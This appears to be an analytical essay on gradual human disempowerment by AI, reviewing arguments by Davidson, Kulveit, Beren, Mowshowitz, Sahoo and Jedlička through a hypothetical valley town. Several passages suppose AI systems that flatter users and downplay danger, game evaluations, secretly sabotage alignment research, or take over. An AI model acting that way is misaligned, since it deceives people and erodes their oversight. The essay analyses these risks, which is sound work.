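Davidson argues that even if people no longer earn wages, income has to go to somebody. If AI systems earn nothing, it all goes to the people who own them. If AI systems earn wages, anyone can buy more chips and run more copies, which should push those wages down to roughly what the copies cost to run. Governments could tax anything left over at more than 50%. People wouldn't need to understand the new economy to profit from it, because AI systems could invest for them, as venture capitalists already do. Humans would still own the wealth, though a few of them might hold most of it.

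*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares such owners to Europe's landed aristocracy on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new industries needed huge investments. Yet within one or two centuries the aristocrats had become a minor force. Factories earned much more than farmland, and many industrialists started with one small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Landowners also couldn't charge industrialists the full value of a site, because only the industrialists knew what a factory there would earn.

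Some of the gains therefore go to newcomers, and the old owners' losses compound. If their share shrinks by 1% in every round of investment, half of it is left after 69 rounds. Beren thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value. If the old owners' share halved in every round, less than 1% of it would be left after seven rounds.

In the comments on Beren's essay, one reader objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this leaves out the families who lost their estates. A more serious objection is that AI systems might work faithfully for their owners, whereas the aristocrats' bankers and engineers worked for themselves. It would be as if aristocrats with a third of the capital also had a third of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer.

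This seems to answer most of the argument about leaks, especially in an order without a goal. A purchasing system with only a local task doesn't save money for itself, so somebody owns what it earns, unless a programmer has set up a firm with no owner. But Beren also argues that owners seldom control what they own. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and someone with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. AI managers would be faster and harder to follow, so people could own the whole economy and still control almost none of it.

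In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from offices that collected customs for the king in about the thirteenth century. The king then had a lot of say over the money and could spend it. Today the agency still carries the king's title in its name, but he no longer has that control.

Kulveit added that people who live off property depend more on the state to protect it. Davidson asked why, since the state already enforces all property rights. Another participant answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

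Davidson proposes that the government give everyone a sum of money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. After that, nobody would depend on the government for new payments each year. The scheme might protect incomes well, but it would do less for influence. If people spend all their returns, their wealth stays the same while the economy grows, so their share of it keeps shrinking.

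Ownership might also become extremely unequal. Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in the AI company xAI, but Americans couldn't do so with their retirement accounts. He expects that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality under full automation, unless the rich become far more generous.

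David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who wrote the original paper with Kulveit, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't collect some small rent forever. But he feared they would be very vulnerable as the useless heads of a machine economy they didn't understand.

### Companies that people own and AI systems run

Ownership would be worth more if people could tell which AI system had done what, and for whom. Today, a group of AI agents from several developers can cause damage and disappear before anyone knows whom to blame. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company to solve this problem, the algorithmic corporation, or *A-corp*. It would have AI managers and human owners, and it would have to disclose the owners' names. It could hold property, sign contracts and face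 lawsuits. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, so a court wouldn't have to work out which of a thousand short-lived copies of an AI system had agreed to something.

A-corps could accumulate resources until AI systems controlled much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits of automation would quite possibly go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Such taxes might do less harm than taxes on people, who may work less when taxed more. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, let a company grow only if it had a record of trustworthy behaviour, or require developers to train AI systems in varied ways so that their goals didn't all match.

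All of these remedies need a legislature that voters still control, so the proposal seems better at helping people keep influence than regain it. If the valley had set up A-corps early, the town could have found out who owned the purchasing system's company and sued it while judges were still human.

A-corps might also make the order more goal-directed. Arbel and colleagues expect that companies whose AI managers pursue conflicting goals will waste their money and fail, leaving companies that each pursue a coherent set of goals. They welcome this because a company with goals has a reason to avoid fines. The town could then identify its opponents and bargain with them, but they would also have lasting reasons to resist it.

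### Leaders who could reach an agreement

A few countries and companies lead the development of AI, and Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of them could all lose power by accident. Honest AI advisers would warn them of the risk. The leaders would also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect to be punished later. At worst, he suggests, they could shelter in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then come out and take control of what those systems had won.

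Kulveit doubts that such people control their institutions even now. He thinks the person at the top of a state or a large corporation is often more its servant than its master. AI systems in a ministry would probably follow the ministry's rules and targets, and the minister would sign whatever they produced. If they served the minister or president personally instead, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, which citizens and other parts of the state would resist.

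Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals. He also asked why a system that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. The valley suggests an answer to the second question. Its river authority does pursue its formal aims, but those aims are speed and legal consistency, and the current water allocation serves both.

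Kulveit and Duvenaud both compare future leaders to kings who kept their titles but lost their power. Another participant in the discussion objected that this loss was hardly gradual. The English executed Charles I and drove out James II, the French executed Louis XVI, and later British kings gave way peacefully with those examples in mind. On this view, the history of monarchy looks more like an AI takeover than like gradual disempowerment. It is also a poor guide to an order without a goal, because the parliaments and industrialists who took power from kings and aristocrats wanted it for themselves, while nobody in the valley wanted the council's power.

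Leaders might also see the danger and accept it. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined a leader who takes a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system do as it pleases with what he leaves behind. Leaders who refused such bargains would fall behind those who took them. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to divide the gains, and often no division is obviously fair.

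In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that if countries can't agree to pause AI development, they will find it much harder to limit AI's use, because every firm and office would have to comply. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find no workable way to do it. Voters would then try another candidate, who would face the same competitive pressures.

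If Davidson is right, the people excluded will have an opponent after all, a small ruling group. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, warned of such a group in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. One measure she favours is giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems.

### Would people still want control?

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the view he was criticising. In his story, about twenty companies in several rival countries build leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they serve their users imperfectly. People who hand over more decisions get ahead of those who don't, and they want to believe they are doing the right thing. Some decide that an AI system is entitled to spend resources on its own projects. Others stop caring what happens in twenty years. Customers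 prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger, so companies offer fewer honest ones. In the end, people have to use AI systems that give them a tiny benefit and put more than 99% of their effort into something else.

Leaders in this story can't coordinate, partly because they can't trust one another's AI systems. One country's system would have to inspect the code and training data of another country's system to confirm that it would keep a treaty. The other country would refuse, fearing that the inspecting system would pass on its secrets, and nobody could trust that system until someone had inspected it too.

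Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. Cultures often change radically because older generations die, and he expects people in this future to live much longer. He also thinks AI systems will have to be honest wherever people can check them, and that this honesty may well extend to subjects people can't check.

The disagreement is partly about what shapes people's wishes. Davidson believes that people with money will decide which books, films and ideas succeed, and that others will imitate those who are visibly flourishing. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what people want to buy. He pointed to anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power, that influence American right-wing debate on Twitter and the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson answered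 that Musk remains exceptionally productive, and that an idea which ruined its believers would still tend to become less popular.

A third participant was more hopeful. The French court read Voltaire, even though he was hostile to it, because hardly anyone who flattered the aristocracy was as witty. If AI made witty writing easy to produce, the side with 1% of the AI writers might be about as entertaining as the side with 99%, and readers could choose the ideas they found more appealing.

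In the valley, time may matter more than propaganda. The council has applied for water sixty times because it still wants to replant the orchards. Residents who grew up with clean water, cheap food and a monthly payment may not see what they would gain from running a river. A society could keep every legal means of regaining influence but gradually stop trying to use them.

### Time to respond

A coup might be over before anyone could stop it, but exclusion through many small steps would take longer. Davidson argues that people would understand the problem much better once it had begun, and would have powerful AI systems to help them respond. They would also have a strong reason to act if everyone was losing badly. He therefore suggests leaving much of the work until the problem has begun.

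Mowshowitz objects that "gradual" might mean only a few years. He also says people will lose the ability to prevent the consequences before they suffer them, and life might seem fine in between. He has little faith in rules that require a human to approve each decision, because reviewers who don't understand what is happening and slow things down by arguing are likely to lose their jobs.

Governments might also ignore a problem they could still solve. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen. AI systems that compete for attention would promote whatever is most alarming today. Governments would move money and experts from preventing slow-moving problems to handling emergencies, and specialists in long-term planning would leave. With fewer people able to question AI systems' recommendations, officials would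 delegate more to them.

Sahoo turns this into a simple model. If *C* is people's capacity to question and change AI decisions, then

next year's *C* = this year's *C* × (1 − *δD* − *α*),

where *D* is the share of decisions that AI systems make, *δ* is the loss that delegation causes, and *α* is a further loss that applies only when people don't use their skills. Sahoo sets *δ* at 8% and *α* at 9%, based on research into organisations and skills. If people delegate everything and stop practising, their capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in less than four years.

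In Sahoo's simulations, people lose the practical ability to recover after 15 to 20 years, though other parameter values give a range of 8 to 50 years. Combining formal ways to challenge AI decisions with rules that direct attention to important problems delays this loss until about year 25. Protected budgets for long-term work delay it until about year 38. Capacity recovers only with a broader redesign that includes requiring people to deliberate on some decisions themselves.

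These dates deserve little weight. The equation allows capacity to fall or stay the same but never rise, so Sahoo partly assumes the irreversibility the model is meant to demonstrate. The main historical evidence is a 39% fall in American federal spending on prevention between 2007 and 2024, from $150 billion to $92 billion, adjusted for inflation. Sahoo describes the 2007 figure as about 86% of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year. Sahoo acknowledges that the model doesn't cover revolutions or sudden collapses.

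The explanation of why governments might respond late is more convincing than the numbers. A burst dam would get the government's attention, but an unplanted orchard might not, because it never becomes an emergency. Sahoo also warns that official complaint channels can make exclusion easier to accept. People see that their objections are recorded and reviewed, but don't notice that the reviewers are AI systems or that hardly any objections succeed. The accurate list of missing documents that the town receives each spring might have this effect.

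### Asking AI systems for help

Gradual exclusion seems to require AI systems that are neither faithful enough to protect people's influence nor hostile enough to seize power. Davidson doubts that this middle state would last. People would lose influence over years, and in that time developers could assign alignment research to millions of AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If the systems were faithful enough to make progress, each generation would help make the next more faithful. If they secretly sabotaged the work instead, the main danger would be an ordinary AI takeover rather than gradual exclusion.

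Davidson admits another possibility, which resembles an order without a goal. The systems might not care whether the research succeeded. They would do whatever earned a good evaluation, but wouldn't try to stop people from designing better evaluations. He thinks people would probably notice the problem and try to fix it, though they might accidentally create a system that did seek power. He also allows that this middle state might persist.

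Mowshowitz thinks that even faithful AI systems wouldn't be enough. He divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people learn to align AI systems and avoid catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they have to keep control of the future while AI systems outperform them at nearly everything. The difficulty, as for Critch's boards, is that whoever leaves an AI system alone gets better results than whoever supervises it, and Mowshowitz knows of no good solution.

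His fallback is to ask the AI systems for one. He considers it reckless to rely on AI to solve alignment, because people would have to trust systems they hadn't yet learned to align. By Phase 2, though, people would have systems they could trust. The plan could still fail if people had already done something irreversible, such as giving everyone access to extremely powerful AI.

Davidson adds that handing decisions to AI systems that are wiser and less selfish than people could be a good thing, and that refusing to do so could be a serious mistake. That may be true of many decisions. But people who delegate decisions are excluded if they can't take back the power to decide, even if the AI systems decide well.

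### Protest when nobody needs your work

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes it worse and treat people as onlookers. But technological upheaval has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Other opponents of AI have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt AI training data.

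Jedlička expects the conflict to grow. People whose livelihoods depend on AI companies might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and radicals who have lost their jobs or independence might oppose them. Countries would also respond in different ways. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules.

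He also thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a healthy bank. He calls this a *social singularity*. If it happened, predictions that people would lose control might help prevent it.

Jedlička argues that today's displaced workers are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier ones. But an article in The New Republic argues that AI removes people's jobs before they can see themselves as a class and form a union. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, since escaping earlier technological traps doesn't guarantee that societies will escape this one.

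Protest might speed up the loss of freedom. Duvenaud points out that governments can tolerate people who block roads because most people have to be at work. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had unlimited time to protest, the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. The state would also have less reason to allow free movement once it no longer needed people to travel to their jobs. He is describing a government that wants to survive, but a policing system whose only task is to keep roads open might do much the same.

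Strikes, mutinies and tax revolts would lose their force as companies and governments stopped needing human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. A boycott could still hurt shops that sell to people, but not a steel firm that sells only to robot factories.

People can still vote and sue when their work is no longer needed, so voting and litigation are more durable than striking. But they only work if institutions obey the result. As long as legislatures and courts can give orders to the licensing office, the town can get its water by winning an election or a lawsuit. Both methods could fail if AI systems came to run the courts and write the laws.

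People don't need any institution's permission to cause physical disruption. A crowd could occupy the sluice gates even if none of its members had had a job in fifty years. Mowshowitz expects the ability to rebel to fade too, presumably because machines could guard the gates. A revolt would have a better chance if no system had the job of defending its target, which is more likely in an order without a goal than under a ruler. But after capturing the gates, the crowd would need to know how to run them.

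That is why differences between countries may be the most useful of Jedlička's mechanisms. A country that kept people in charge would still have engineers who could operate a canal and judges who could decide a dispute. It could train the town's residents, or make trade depend on better treatment of them. It would have to survive competition with faster, AI-run countries, but a slow country doesn't necessarily disappear as a slow company might. If even one such country lasted, exclusion elsewhere would be much easier to reverse.

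War could also make people useful again if it destroyed enough machines. That would be a terrible way to regain influence, and the people who regained it might be left with very little.

### No opponent, but nobody to win over

Reformers in the valley would have some unusual advantages. Officials in the Robodebt scandal concealed the weakness of their legal case, and planters paid to undo reform after the American Civil War. In an order without a goal, nobody has a general reason to do either. If the town asked why its applications kept failing, the AI systems could show it exactly how the rules of the licensing office, the bank and the canal scheduler combine to block them, and might even draft better rules. Some systems would still defend their own tasks, but none would be preparing to resist the town's next attempt at reform.

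This matters if people can keep trying. Suppose each yearly attempt at reform has an independent 5% chance of success. After sixty attempts, the town has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If a ruler learned from each attempt and halved the chance of the next one, the town would have only about a 10% chance of ever succeeding. The town's sixty applications weren't independent attempts, though, because each one faced the same three rules.

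Past reformers could usually find a person or body with the power to change things. According to one participant in the discussion of Davidson's notes, some kings and aristocrats gave up power partly because writers had convinced them. Other rulers lost a war or an election, and the winners took over their offices.

In the valley, persuading or replacing the river authority's commissioner would change nothing, and the canals could stay full even if the town beat the bank in court. To succeed, the town would need an authority that could change all three rules at once. The AI systems could help design one in an afternoon, but somebody would still need the power to set it up.
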